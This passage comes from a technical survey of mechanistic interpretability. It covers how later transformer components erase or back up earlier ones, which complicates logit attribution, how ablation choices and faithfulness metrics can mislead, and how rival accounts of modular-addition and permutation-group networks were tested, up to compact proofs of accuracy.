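The ratio is 1 when $v$ is fully present and 0 when nothing is left along its direction. Over 300 samples of training text, head 0.2 (the third head in the first layer) gave the most striking result. Its ratio rose to about 1 when the head wrote its output, stayed there through layer 1, and fell to 0.12 after the attention heads in layer 2.

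To find the heads responsible, they computed the same ratio for each later part's output instead of for the residual stream. Six of the eight heads in layer 2 consistently wrote in the opposite direction to head 0.2. The combined output of these six heads had a median ratio of −0.907, so they removed about 91% of what head 0.2 had written.

Two heads can write in opposite directions without either responding to the other. To test whether the six heads were responding to head 0.2, Janiak and colleagues subtracted its output from the stream the six heads use to compute their values, and left the rest of the model's inputs unchanged. The ratio after layer 2's heads was 0.91 instead of 0.12, so most of the removal depended on the six heads reading head 0.2's output.

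They then measured the effect on attribution. At every position in 30 samples of text, they took the model's two most likely next tokens and split the difference between their logits. Since the six heads also do other work, they counted only the portion of those heads' contributions that came from reading head 0.2. This portion had a correlation of −0.70 with head 0.2's own contribution, and a slope of −0.61. For each unit that attribution credited to head 0.2, the six heads took back about 0.61 on average. (The 91% refers to the whole output vector, whereas the 61% refers only to its effect on the two tokens' logits.)

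Finally, they wrote four prompts designed to mislead an analyst. They looked for tokens whose unembedding columns align with head 0.2's output, and made each of those tokens the natural next word. One prompt was "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", for which the model's logit for "bottom" is 1.07 higher than its logit for "top". Attribution assigned head 0.2 a substantial role in the prediction on all four prompts. But when they fed the head unrelated text, its attribution hardly changed, so its output favoured "bottom" over "top" even when the text had nothing to do with cupboards. When they did the same to the head with the highest attribution on each prompt, that head's contribution changed drastically.

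This last experiment combines two problems. Head 0.2 has a constant lean towards some tokens, and later heads cancel most of it. The lean alone would mislead an analyst. Averaging over prompts with different right answers, as Janiak and colleagues recommend, exposes the lean. Showing that later heads cancel it takes an intervention such as activation patching, which they also recommend.

### Erasure between neighbouring layers

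Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, looked for a similar pattern in seven families of language models. Over about 100,000 tokens, they measured the cosine similarity between what each layer adds to the stream and what the next layer adds. Unrelated random vectors of 4,096 numbers would almost always have a similarity within 0.05 of zero. In five families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, neighbouring layers averaged about −0.2, and some pairs reached −0.4. Layers further apart did not oppose each other on average.

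If two layers write vectors of equal length, a similarity of −0.2 means the later layer removes 20% of what the earlier one wrote. This removal is much weaker than the erasure of head 0.2's output, but it occurs several times on nearly every token.

To test for dependence, Patrawala and colleagues scaled one layer's contribution to the next layer's input up or down. The next layer opposed a larger contribution more strongly and a smaller one less. When they removed the contribution, the next layer sometimes wrote in the same direction as the missing contribution. The same layer can thus erase the previous layer's output in a normal run and partly restore it when it is removed. Patrawala and colleagues caution that such extreme changes put the model in states it never normally reaches.

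Of the directions that made up the largest share of a layer's output, the next layer cancelled some almost completely and strengthened others by about half. Patrawala and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that a layer writes several possible readings of a token and the next layer, with more context, removes the wrong ones.

The measurements also covered whole vectors, not logits, so they don't show how much of a layer's attribution the next layer cancels, which depends on whether the deleted directions affect the tokens of interest. The pattern was absent from GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models. Since researchers have tested attribution mostly on GPT-2, those tests may make it look more reliable than it is in newer models.

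### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues discovered backup heads when they checked whether they had missed any name movers in GPT-2 small. They removed all the known ones at once and expected the model to fail, but the logit difference fell by only 5%. They then found the eight backup heads by path patching the model with those name movers removed. In the intact model, four of these backup heads behaved much like name movers. Two others attended equally to both names, and the remaining two favoured the subject, which is the wrong answer.

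Wang and colleagues guessed that dropout causes self-repair, because it forces a model to cope with missing parts during training. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) showed in *The Hydra Effect* that dropout can't be the whole explanation. They found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla, Google DeepMind's language model, which was trained without dropout.

In an experiment on 1,209 factual prompts, researchers compared each layer's direct effect on the top token's centred logit with the total effect of replacing the layer's output. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. We might expect the opposite, because replacing a layer's output removes both its direct contribution and the input it gives to later layers.

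To find out why, McGrath and colleagues measured every later layer's contribution again in the damaged run. When they removed attention layer 18 on one prompt, attention layer 20 contributed much more than before, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They called this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads. Late MLP layers, which had been lowering the top token's logit, also lowered it less once the attention layer that promoted the token was gone.

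In the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Their shares changed with depth, and by layer 23 of 32 almost all of the response came from MLP layers that had stopped erasing. Averages of "self-repair" can therefore combine backup, where the removed layer had supplied the logit, with erasure, where later layers had been cancelling most of what it wrote.

### How complete the repair is

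Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied single heads on ordinary text, usually a million tokens per model. They defined

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta \ell - \Delta \text{DE},$$

where $\Delta \ell$ is the change in the right token's logit after an ablation and $\Delta \text{DE}$ is the change in the head's own attributed contribution. For head A at the start of this section, that is $-0.5 - (-2) = 1.5$, both when B erases A's output and when B backs A up. The formula measures how much later parts compensate but doesn't show how they do it.

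In several model families, Rushing and Nanda found that later parts made up for only part of a missing head's contribution on average. The amount varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens, later parts more than made up for the loss, so the right token's logit rose when they removed a head that had been promoting it. McGrath and colleagues had found that layer 23's direct effect accounted for 92% of the variance in the response to its removal. But for single heads on ordinary text, no fixed correction would turn an attribution into a total effect.

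A few neurons often did much of the repair. In Llama-7B, the most responsive neuron in the final MLP layer made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in more than 40% of cases. Such neurons often lowered the correct token's logit before the ablation and lowered it less afterwards. But different neurons responded on different prompts. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most responsive on more than 16% of the tokens where repair was strongest. Averaging each neuron's response over all prompts could easily hide these neurons.

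### Repair by the final normalisation

Rushing and Nanda also found self-repair for heads with no later heads or neurons to compensate for them. In Pythia models, each layer's heads and neurons run in parallel, so only the final normalisation comes after the heads in the last layer. Removing a head usually lowers the normalisation scale $\sigma$, which enlarges everything that remains. Suppose the right token has a logit of 15, the head contributes 0.5, and removing it enlarges the rest by 2%. The logit then falls by only 0.21, because the change in scale offsets more than half of the head's contribution.

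The choice of ablation affects the result. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it contributed most, replacing its output with zeros reduced the normalisation scale every time, while replacing it with its output on other text did so 91% of the time. Rushing and Nanda advise against zero ablation for this reason, and suggest holding the scale fixed when ablating.

They estimate that normalisation contributes about 30%, but they describe this in one place as a share of the head's direct effect and in another as a share of the self-repair. Their calculation divides by the direct effect. It also counts negative shares as zero and shares above 100% as 100%, so the figure is only a rough guide.

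Whether a change in scale counts as self-repair depends on the definition of a direct effect. Rushing and Nanda hold the scale fixed when they compute the direct effect, so they count any change in scale as repair, while Baroni and colleagues recompute the scale and so include the change in the direct effect. Anyone reporting self-repair should therefore state which definition they use.

### Heads that suppress a prediction

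Direct logit attribution often finds a few heads that lower the right answer's logit. In the name circuit, these are the negative name movers, 10.7 and 11.10. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explains what head 10.7 does across ordinary text. When earlier parts of the model predict a token that has already appeared, the head attends to the earlier appearance and lowers that token's logit. For example, after "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again. The head lowers the logit for "love", which makes "war" more likely.

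The weights support this account. The matrix $\text{MLP}_0(W_E)\,W_{OV} W_U$ gives the head's effect on every logit when it attends to a given token, where $\text{MLP}_0(W_E)$ is the embedding after the first MLP layer. For 84.7% of tokens in the vocabulary, the token's own logit was among the ten that fell most. McDougall and colleagues also gave the head a query that represented a confident prediction of one token. For 95.7% of the vocabulary, the head attended more to that token than to any other.

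They then tested how much of the head's behaviour this mechanism explains. They kept only its suppression of tokens it attended to, and only for the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly. Everything else in the head's direct output took its average value. With $\bar D_{\text{kept}}$ for the resulting average change in the model's predictions, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, and $\bar D_{\text{removed}}$ for the change when they averaged out the head's whole direct effect,

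$$1 - \frac{\bar D_{\text{kept}}}{\bar D_{\text{removed}}} = 76.9\% .$$

This is strong evidence for the head's main role, but McDougall and colleagues do not explain exactly when or how strongly the head suppresses a token.

A component with a negative attribution can still lower the model's average loss. Suppose only two tokens are possible and one is right 70% of the time. If the model always gives that token a probability of 0.9, its average loss is 0.76. If a head subtracts 1.35 from the token's logit, the probability falls to 0.7 and the average loss to 0.61. The head's attribution is negative on the 70% of prompts where the token is right, so an analyst who studied only those prompts would conclude the head does harm. The name task has this problem, because GPT-2 small prefers the right name on more than 99% of the prompts.

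Removing head 10.7's direct effect in GPT-2 small changed the model from overconfident to underconfident. This fits Wang and colleagues' earlier guess that negative heads hedge against high-loss mistakes. McDougall and colleagues caution that the better calibration may be a side effect of suppressing careless copying.

Something similar may happen in a much smaller model. Bhargav and Gu (2024), in *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers*, trained a three-layer transformer to continue sequences in which each vector is a multiple of the previous one plus a constant vector. The heads in the first layer pushed the output towards the right vector, and those in the last layer pushed it away. They propose that the first layer overshoots and the last layer corrects it. This is plausible because the training loss penalised outputs that were too large as well as those that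 were too small. They inferred the correction from attribution and from the last layer's weights. A more direct test would be to change the first layer's output and see whether the last layer's contribution changes in response.

Copy suppression also produces self-repair, because head 10.7 has less to suppress if the name movers stop promoting "Mary". When McDougall and colleagues removed name movers, the two negative heads accounted for 39% of the compensation. When a name mover copies a name, the negative heads attend to that name more and the backup heads attend to it less. Removing the name movers therefore weakens the suppression and strengthens the backup copying, and both changes raise the logit difference.

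### Finding erasure and backup

The following procedure separates the cases:

1. For each part and each prompt, compute the direct effect and the total effect. For the total effect, replace the part's output with its value on other prompts.
2. Compute every later part's contribution in both the normal and the ablated run. Together with any change in the normalisation, the differences should account for the gap between the direct and total effects.
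3. Look for later parts whose contribution changed. A contribution that opposed the ablated part and shrank suggests erasure or suppression. One that was near zero and grew suggests backup.
4. Test whether the later part depends on the earlier one by removing the earlier part's output from the later part's input alone.

The fourth step is necessary because both heads in an opposite-signed pair may be responding to something earlier in the model. If so, the later head will keep subtracting when the analyst hides the earlier head's output from it. The analyst also has to choose correctly which of the later head's inputs to test. In gelu-4l, the erasing heads read head 0.2 through their values. Head 10.7 responds to a prediction through its queries, so testing only its values could miss the dependence.

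The second step is worth doing even for important parts whose direct and total effects match. Suppose A adds 2 to the logit, B erases 1.5 of it, and a third head, C, uses A's output to add another 1.5. Removing A then lowers the logit by exactly 2, the same as A's direct effect, so comparing the two effects doesn't reveal either interaction.

For a suspected backup, the analyst can also remove both heads together. In the backup example from the table, removing A alone lowers the logit by 0.5 and removing B alone doesn't change it, but removing both lowers it by 2.

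Some recent work reports both kinds of measurement. For example, *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) uses mean ablation alongside direct logit attribution with a fixed normalisation scale. This covers the first step, but locating the parts that compensate requires the other three steps.

### Whether the attribution is wrong

Janiak and colleagues call attribution misleading when later heads erase what it measures. McGrath and colleagues similarly argue that if later layers are certain to undo part of an output, its direct effect on the logits no longer straightforwardly shows what the output does. Patrawala and colleagues' findings extend this worry to most current families of open models.

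Attribution can be defended as a correct measure of something narrower, the direct effect. McGrath and colleagues prove that, with the normalisation scale held fixed, a layer's attribution equals its direct effect under zero ablation. In Baroni and colleagues' version of GPT-2 small without normalisation, attribution matches the true direct effect exactly. The gap between the two was 58% in a copy that was fine-tuned but kept its normalisation, so fine-tuning alone does not explain the match. Any remaining difference between direct and total effect in the model without normalisation comes from how later parts respond, which attribution is not meant to measure.

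Total effects also have a weakness, because they describe a damaged model. Rushing and Nanda ask whether a head with a large direct effect and perfect backup is irrelevant, or important but compensated for. That depends on what the analyst wants to know. Attribution is the better guide to how the model produced its answer in the normal run, because the head did supply it, while total effect better predicts what would happen without the head.

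When a later head erases an earlier head's output, both attributions are correct but neither means much alone. Reporting the two heads as a unit with a net contribution of 0.5 is more informative. This may still understate the earlier head's importance, since other parts of the model can use its output before the later head removes it.

Rushing and Nanda are fairly optimistic about choosing which parts belong in a circuit, because a few parts usually matter far more than the rest and will stand out even if self-repair hides much of their effect. The main risk is missing parts that are near the threshold for inclusion or whose removal is almost fully repaired. The name movers, the heads that normally copy the answer to the output, are an example of nearly complete repair. They would look almost irrelevant if judged only by the 5% drop when Wang and colleagues removed them all.

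## Testing whether the account describes the mechanism

An account traced from the logits back to the tokens is still a hypothesis, even after the analyst has allowed for self-repair. The table lists the tests for it, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Test | What a good result rules out | What can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | A formula unrelated to the model's values | A wrong formula that resembles the right one |
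| Ablation | A part that the output doesn't depend on | A wrong description of what the part does |
| Replacing a part by its claimed formula | A formula that omits something the output needs | Small errors that add up over several steps |
| Causal scrubbing | Dependence on information that the account leaves out | An account too vague to exclude much |
| Predicting errors or behaviour on new inputs | An account that fits only the inputs already studied | A rival account with the same prediction |
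| A proof of accuracy | Any gap between account and weights that could change the answers covered | Another account that is also true |

### Variance explained

A wrong formula can explain most of the variance, as two rival algorithms for modular addition show. Both place the numbers around a circle, like the hours on a clock face. The "clock" algorithm adds the angles of the two numbers, and is the one Nanda and colleagues found in their addition model. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, described a rival. The "pizza" algorithm takes the midpoint between the two numbers' points, which lies inside the circle, and works out which slice of the disc it falls in. At a single frequency $w$, the two algorithms give the logits

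$$\ell_c^{\text{clock}} = \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big), \qquad \ell_c^{\text{pizza}} = \Big|\cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\Big| \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big).$$

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. Yip and colleagues' integral has the same factor and shows how ReLU neurons can carry out the pizza algorithm.

Zhong and colleagues trained one-layer transformers to add modulo 59. In one model, they fixed the attention to weight both numbers equally. They kept only one circle of its embedding at a time and compared the resulting logits with the pizza and clock formulas. The pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance and the clock formula about 75%. An analyst who knew only the clock formula might have accepted 75% as a reasonable fit.

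In fact, the clock formula would do well even in a perfect pizza model. With the best choice of scale, it would explain

$$\frac{\big(\text{average of } |\cos|\big)^2}{\text{average of } \cos^2} = \frac{(2/\pi)^2}{1/2} = \frac{8}{\pi^2} \approx 81\% .$$

Nanda and colleagues reported 95% for their five waves, which is more than a pure pizza model could reach. This comparison makes the 95% stronger evidence for the clock formula than it would be alone. In general, a percentage means little until the analyst knows what the best alternative would score.

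### Zero, mean and resampling ablation

Ablation tests whether the output depends on a part, but the result varies with what the analyst puts in the part's place.

| Replacement | What it removes | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | The part's whole output, including any constant | The damage may come from losing the constant |
| Average over many prompts | Differences between those prompts | The average keeps whatever the prompts have in common |
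| Value from another prompt (resampling) | Information about this prompt | The new value may push towards a different answer |

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) describes a case where the conclusion depends on the choice. Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, answered ten questions about capital cities, each with two options. Zeroing 12 selected neurons lowered the logit difference between the options by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons hardly changed it. The selected neurons' effects were almost perfectly additive, and zeroing them had a similar effect on ten new questions. By the usual standards, these neurons look like part of the mechanism for recalling capitals.

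But replacing the neurons' activations with averages, or with values from other capital questions, had almost no effect. The activations were nearly the same on every question, with a typical size of 2.53 and a typical deviation of 0.12. Zeroing them removed a constant that the model relies on, much as zeroing the equals sign's vector did in the addition model. The comparison with random neurons couldn't detect this, because random neurons rarely supply a constant this important.

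Averages can also mislead if they keep the information a head provides. In early work on the name circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced heads' outputs with averages over other name prompts. Removing the duplicate token and induction heads this way did little damage, which made them look unimportant. But every prompt in the average contained a repeated name, so the average still carried the information that some name was repeated. When Wang and colleagues later averaged over prompts with three different names, the heads' importance became clear.

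The choice of ablation also changes the score of a whole circuit. Analysts often ablate everything outside the circuit and report the share of the logit difference that remains, which they call faithfulness. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) recomputed this score for the name circuit. Resampling gave lower scores than averaging, and averaging over a larger set of prompts gave higher ones. Ablating connections outside the circuit instead of parts also changed the score. Some combinations gave scores above 100% or below zero. If the original researchers had used one of those combinations, they might have chosen a different circuit. A faithfulness score therefore needs to be reported with the type of ablation, the prompts that supplied the replacement values and whether the analyst removed parts or connections.

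### Replacing a part by its claimed formula

Replacing a part of the model with the formula claimed for it tests the description, because the model should work as before if the formula is right. Removing the part shows only that it matters. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the neurons' activations in the addition model with the formulas fitted to them, the loss stayed almost the same.

Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistically Interpreting a Transformer-based 2-SAT Solver*, distinguish four versions of this test. The analyst can compare either the intermediate values or the model's final output. In both cases, the analyst can either test each step separately by feeding it the model's real activations or run the account from the input up to that step. They point out that Nanda and colleagues tested the steps separately but didn't chain them together.

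Chaining matters because errors can compound, as they do in a trace through several layers. Palumbo and colleagues estimate the error rate in each version, with a confidence interval, by counting disagreements on a test set. This takes little compute. An analyst who has already written a formula for every step has little reason not to run the whole chain.

### Causal scrubbing

An analyst can often say what a part depends on without having a formula for its output. Causal scrubbing, which researchers at Redwood Research introduced in 2022, tests such claims by resampling. The analyst states what information each part uses, then works back from the output, replacing each part's value with its value on another prompt where that information is the same. Parts outside the account get values from unrelated prompts. If the account is right, these replacements should not harm the model's performance.

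In the subtraction model, for example, neuron 17's effect on the sign depends only on $a - b$, according to the account. The analyst could therefore replace the neuron's activation on 46 − 16 with its activation on 80 − 50. The neuron's waves might differ between the two prompts, so the swap would test whether the waves affect the sign.

Variengien applied causal scrubbing to the name circuit. The first version allowed attention heads to interact only through the connections in the circuit, but let every MLP layer act on any path. The scrubbed model's logit difference averaged 1.85, about half of the original, with a standard deviation of 2.13. The 22% reported earlier came from a stricter version that kept only direct interactions between heads. If the values in the first version were roughly normally distributed, the scrubbed model would give the wrong name a higher logit on about one prompt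 in five, whereas GPT-2 small does so on fewer than one in a hundred.

Half of the effect is a substantial share for 26 of 144 heads, but the rest must depend on information that the account leaves out. The two versions also show that a vaguer account can score higher. An account in which every part may depend on the whole prompt would score 100% and explain nothing, so a score is only meaningful alongside a statement of what the account rules out.

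### Predicting errors

A good account should let us predict where the model will fail. The name circuit finds the answer by ruling out the name that appears twice, which suggests that repeating the right name as well should cause errors. Wang and colleagues added a sentence that repeated it, and GPT-2 small then ranked the wrong name above the right one on 23.4% of prompts, up from 0.7% without the added sentence. They acknowledged that they could have found such prompts without knowing the circuit. The result supports the general idea that repeating a name makes the model less likely to choose it, but provides little evidence about which heads are responsible.

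The pizza algorithm gives a more distinctive prediction, that a model using a single circle should fail at certain values of $a - b$. On a clock face, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, as are 2 and 8. Both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, although their sums differ, so a model that uses only the midpoint can't distinguish them. With 59 numbers no two are exactly opposite, but some pairs nearly are. Zhong and colleagues tested this by keeping only one circle in the embedding of the model with fixed attention. Accuracy fell to 32.8% overall, and to zero at certain values of $a - b$, as predicted. With three circles it was 91.4%, because pairs that are opposite on one circle usually aren't on another. A model with ordinary attention kept 100% accuracy with three circles, and its accuracy did not depend on $a - b$.

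### Are the clock and the pizza the same algorithm?

Later work has questioned whether these are two different algorithms. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes both as an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders after division by several smaller numbers. In one of Zhong and colleagues' published pizza models, a group of neurons has a frequency of 15, so its pattern repeats every $59/15 \approx 3.93$ numbers. A neuron in this group that fires strongly for $a$ also fires strongly for $a + 4$ and $a - 4$, roughly as a detector for remainders modulo 4 would. Several such groups together single out one answer. A published clock model shows the same pattern.

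Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, looked at the neurons' pre-activations. They treat each pre-activation as a wave in $a$ plus a wave in $b$. If both waves have the same shift $\varphi$, then

$$\cos(wa+\varphi) + \cos(wb+\varphi) = \cos\varphi\,(\cos wa + \cos wb) - \sin\varphi\,(\sin wa + \sin wb).$$

The result depends only on the two sums in brackets, whatever the shift. These sums are twice the midpoint's coordinates, so all the neurons at that frequency take their input from the pizza's disc. In both the published clock model and the pizza model, two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation in the pre-activations of one group of neurons sharing a frequency, and the points formed a disc. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the two designs learn the same algorithm and that the clock, as Zhong and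 colleagues described it, does not arise naturally.

The newer work's evidence comes from the pre-activations, while much of the evidence that the pizza and clock models differ comes from the logits. Zhong and colleagues measured how much the right answer's logit varies among pairs with the same $a - b$, relative to how much it varies among all pairs. The ratio was 0.17 in their pizza model and 0.85 in their clock model, so the logit depended heavily on $a - b$ in the pizza model and only weakly in the clock model. Two models can share a first step and still differ later. The newer work is good evidence against the claim that attention has already added the angles before the neurons act, but a full account of the clock model would also have to explain how its logits become nearly independent of $a - b$.

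### Groups, cosets and representations

Researchers have also proposed three accounts of how networks learn to combine permutations. A permutation is a reordering, such as a shuffle of a row of cards, and $ab$ means doing shuffle $a$ and then shuffle $b$. All the shuffles of $n$ cards form a group called $S_n$. This means that doing two shuffles in a row gives another shuffle, that $(ab)c = a(bc)$, that one shuffle leaves every card in place, and that every shuffle can be undone. $S_3$ has 6 members and $S_5$ has 120.

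Suppose $a$ swaps the first two of three cards and $b$ swaps the last two. Under $ab$, card 1 moves to position 2 and then to position 3. Under $ba$, it stays in position 1 and then moves to position 2, so the order matters.

A subgroup is a smaller group inside the larger one. The two shuffles in $S_3$ that leave card 1 in place form a subgroup, because doing one after the other still leaves card 1 in place. Following each of them with the same shuffle gives a coset. Here, each coset contains the two shuffles that send card 1 to a particular position, so the six shuffles fall into three cosets.

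A representation gives every shuffle a matrix, such that multiplying the matrices corresponds to doing the shuffles in turn. With $\rho(a)$ for the matrix of $a$, this means $\rho(a)\rho(b) = \rho(ab)$. For the example above,

$$\begin{pmatrix}0&1&0\\1&0&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&0&1\\0&1&0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0&0&1\\1&0&0\\0&1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The first row of the product has its 1 in the third column because card 1 ends in position 3. All such matrices leave the row vector $(1,1,1)$ unchanged. Removing this redundant direction gives the standard representation, which has 2 × 2 matrices for $S_3$ and 4 × 4 matrices for $S_5$. The simpler sign representation gives each shuffle a single number, 1 if it takes an even number of swaps and −1 if it takes an odd number.

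### The case for matrix multiplication

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained networks to predict $ab$ from $a$ and $b$. Their main network, trained on $S_5$, has separate embeddings for the two inputs and one layer of 128 ReLU neurons, with no attention. They concluded that it looks up $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$, multiplies them and scores each candidate answer $c$ by

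$$\text{tr}\big(\rho(ab)\,\rho(c^{-1})\big),$$

where tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and $c^{-1}$ is the shuffle that undoes $c$. The trace is largest when $c = ab$.

The first evidence came from the logits, which had correlations of 0.509 with the trace for the sign representation and 0.767 with the trace for the standard representation. The two traces are uncorrelated with each other, so together they explain $0.509^2 + 0.767^2 \approx 85\%$ of the variance. The weights were consistent with this, since both embedding matrices lay almost entirely in the directions that belong to these two representations, using 17 of a possible 120 dimensions.

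Chughtai and colleagues could recover the entries of $\rho(ab)$ from the neurons' activations, but these entries explained only 11% of the variance in the neurons tied to the standard representation. The original loss was $2.38 \cdot 10^{-6}$. Removing the standard representation's entries raised it to 7.55, while replacing the neurons with the matrix entries lowered it to $7.0 \cdot 10^{-7}$.

The activations add less evidence beyond the logits than they seem to. The logits are a linear function of the activations, so if the logits follow the trace formula, the entries of $\rho(ab)$ must be readable from the activations, however the neurons produced them. Removing those entries would then ruin any network whose logits follow the formula. None of these tests shows that the neurons multiply matrices, and Chughtai and colleagues did not work out how the neurons would do this with ReLU for the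 standard representation.

### The case for cosets

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, used the same setup and looked at the pre-activations, each of which is the sum of a share from $a$ and a share from $b$. When they plotted one neuron's share from $a$, they saw only a few distinct values, one for each coset of a 20-member subgroup of $S_5$. They then checked every neuron against all 156 subgroups of $S_5$. Across 128 networks trained on $S_5$ and 100 trained on $S_6$, over 99% of neurons were at least somewhat concentrated on cosets, and for most of them the variation within cosets was negligible.

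The three cards show how such a neuron helps. Let $i$ be the position to which $a$ sends card 1, and let $j$ be the position from which $b$ moves a card to position 3. Suppose the share from $a$ is $2 - i$ and the share from $b$ is $j - 2$. The pre-activation is then

$$(2 - i) + (j - 2) = j - i .$$

It is zero exactly when $i = j$, which means $ab$ sends card 1 to position 3. If the neuron fires, $ab$ doesn't send card 1 there, and the neuron's output weights lower the logits of all answers that do. ReLU outputs zero when $j$ is smaller than $i$, so the network needs a second neuron with the signs reversed to detect those cases. Enough neurons of this kind rule out every wrong answer.

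Stander and colleagues then changed the networks in ways for which this account makes definite predictions.

| Change to the $S_5$ networks | Average accuracy | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | $1.97 \cdot 10^{-6}$ |
| Exchange the embeddings for the two inputs | 1% | 4.76 |
| Reverse the sign of both shares | 100% | $1.97 \cdot 10^{-6}$ |
| Reverse the sign of the share from $a$ only | 0% | 22.4 |
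| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | $3.69 \cdot 10^{-13}$ |

In the card example, the absolute value would make a neuron fire whenever $i$ and $j$ differ, so one neuron could replace two. Switching to the absolute value cut the network's loss by a factor of about five million, even though the network had never trained with that function. Stander and colleagues note that the matrix account doesn't predict this drop.

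They also argued that most of the earlier evidence fits both accounts. The card example shows why the logits can't be used to tell them apart. The trace of $\rho(ab)\rho(c^{-1})$ in the standard representation is the number of cards that $ab$ and $c$ send to the same position, minus one. A network that counts shared cosets computes the same number. Stander and colleagues found no evidence that the weights hold a table of matrices or that the neurons multiply them, except for the sign representation, where the matrices are single numbers.

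### The structure both had missed

*Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) found that both groups had described individual neurons correctly but not how the neurons work together. The matrix account treats ReLU as a black box. In the coset account, a neuron's shares are constant on cosets and cancel for certain products, but many choices of values would satisfy these conditions, and some of them would make a bad network. The coset account also doesn't explain why each neuron uses a single representation, since a function that is constant on cosets generally mixes several.

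| Evidence | Where it comes from | Does matrix multiplication explain it? | Do cosets explain it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two traces explain 85% of the variance | Logits | Yes | Yes |
| Entries of $\rho(ab)$ are readable | Activations | Yes | Yes |
| Each neuron uses one representation | Weights | Yes | Only partly |
| Shares are constant on cosets | Pre-activations | No | Yes |
| Neurons for the same coset have similar output weights | Weights | No | Yes |

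The missing piece is a small set of vectors that the matrices permute among themselves. In $S_3$, the 2 × 2 matrices rotate and reflect an equilateral triangle, so they exchange its three corners. Let $u$ and $v$ be corners, written as row vectors, and let $d$ be a fixed direction. Wu and colleagues found one neuron, or a group that acts as one, for every pair of corners, and together they give

$$\ell_c = -\sum_{u,v} u\,\rho(c)\,v^T\; \text{ReLU}\big(u\,\rho(a)\,d^T - d\,\rho(b)\,v^T\big).$$

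The first term inside the ReLU moves corner $u$ by $a$ and measures how far the result lies along $d$. The second moves corner $v$ by the inverse of $b$ and measures along the same direction. The two terms cancel when $ab$ sends $u$ to $v$, which is the coset condition. If they don't cancel and the neuron fires, it lowers the logits of answers that send $u$ to $v$ relative to the others. The formula therefore contains both the representation matrices and the cosets, but the network can compute it without multiplying $\rho(a)$ by $\rho(b)$.

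We can check the formula on three cards. We put the corners at distance 1 from the centre and scale $d$ so that the corners lie at 1, 0 and −1 along it. This gives the same shares as in the coset example. For every one of the 36 pairs of shuffles, the right answer gets a logit of 2, two wrong answers get 0.5 and the other three get −1.

The account also explains why networks trained on $S_5$ learn the standard representation more often than another one whose matrices are the same size, a question Chughtai and colleagues had left open. The smallest set of vectors that the standard representation permutes has 5 members, which requires $5^2 = 25$ neurons, while the other representation's smallest set has 10, which requires $10^2 = 100$.

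Wu and colleagues were cautious about Stander and colleagues' interventions, so they repeated them on a network where they knew the coset explanation could not hold. The results went in the same direction. Interventions like these can refute an account, but an account that passes them has weaker support than the table suggests.

### Compact proofs

To test their own account more strictly, Wu and colleagues turned it into a proof of accuracy. Anyone can establish a small network's accuracy by running it on all its inputs, which for $S_5$ means 14,400 pairs. This brute-force check is exact but uses no understanding of the network. If an account captures the mechanism, it should allow a shorter check, which Wu and colleagues call a compact proof. Theirs has three steps:

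1. Build an idealised network that follows the formula exactly, using the account's label for each neuron.
2. Calculate the right answer's lead over its nearest rival in the idealised network.
3. For each pair of inputs, calculate an upper limit on how much smaller the lead could be in the real network. If this limit is less than the idealised lead, the real network must give the right answer.

The share of pairs that pass is a guaranteed lower bound on accuracy. This holds even if the account is false, because a bad account produces an idealised network far from the real one, so the pairs fail.

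The formula's symmetry makes the proof faster. Moving the corners by $a$ and by the inverse of $b$ only changes their order in the sum, so $\ell_c$ depends only on $a^{-1}cb^{-1}$. For the correct answer, this is always the identity permutation. The correct answer's lead is therefore the same for every pair, and the second step needs only one forward pass.

Across 100 networks trained on $S_5$, the check took an average of 0.75 seconds, compared with 2.20 for brute force. It guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks and guaranteed nothing for nearly half. In many of the networks with no guarantee, Wu and colleagues found that the weights departed from the formula, for example because the direction $d$ varied between neurons. These networks still had the properties that the two earlier papers had described, so only the attempt at a proof revealed the departure.

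The earlier explanations alone gave no useful bound. The check based on cosets guaranteed only 0% accuracy for every network, because it had to use the worst case for everything the coset account leaves open. This is weak evidence against the coset account, since the proof may have failed only because the analyst made overly pessimistic assumptions when turning the account into mathematics. By contrast, a bound close to the true accuracy is strong evidence for an account.

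Such a proof is useful as a measure of how well we understand these networks. It isn't needed to find their accuracy, because brute force does that in two seconds. The method is hard to extend to language models, where the number of possible inputs is enormous and nobody has a formula for every neuron.

### When several accounts fit the same model

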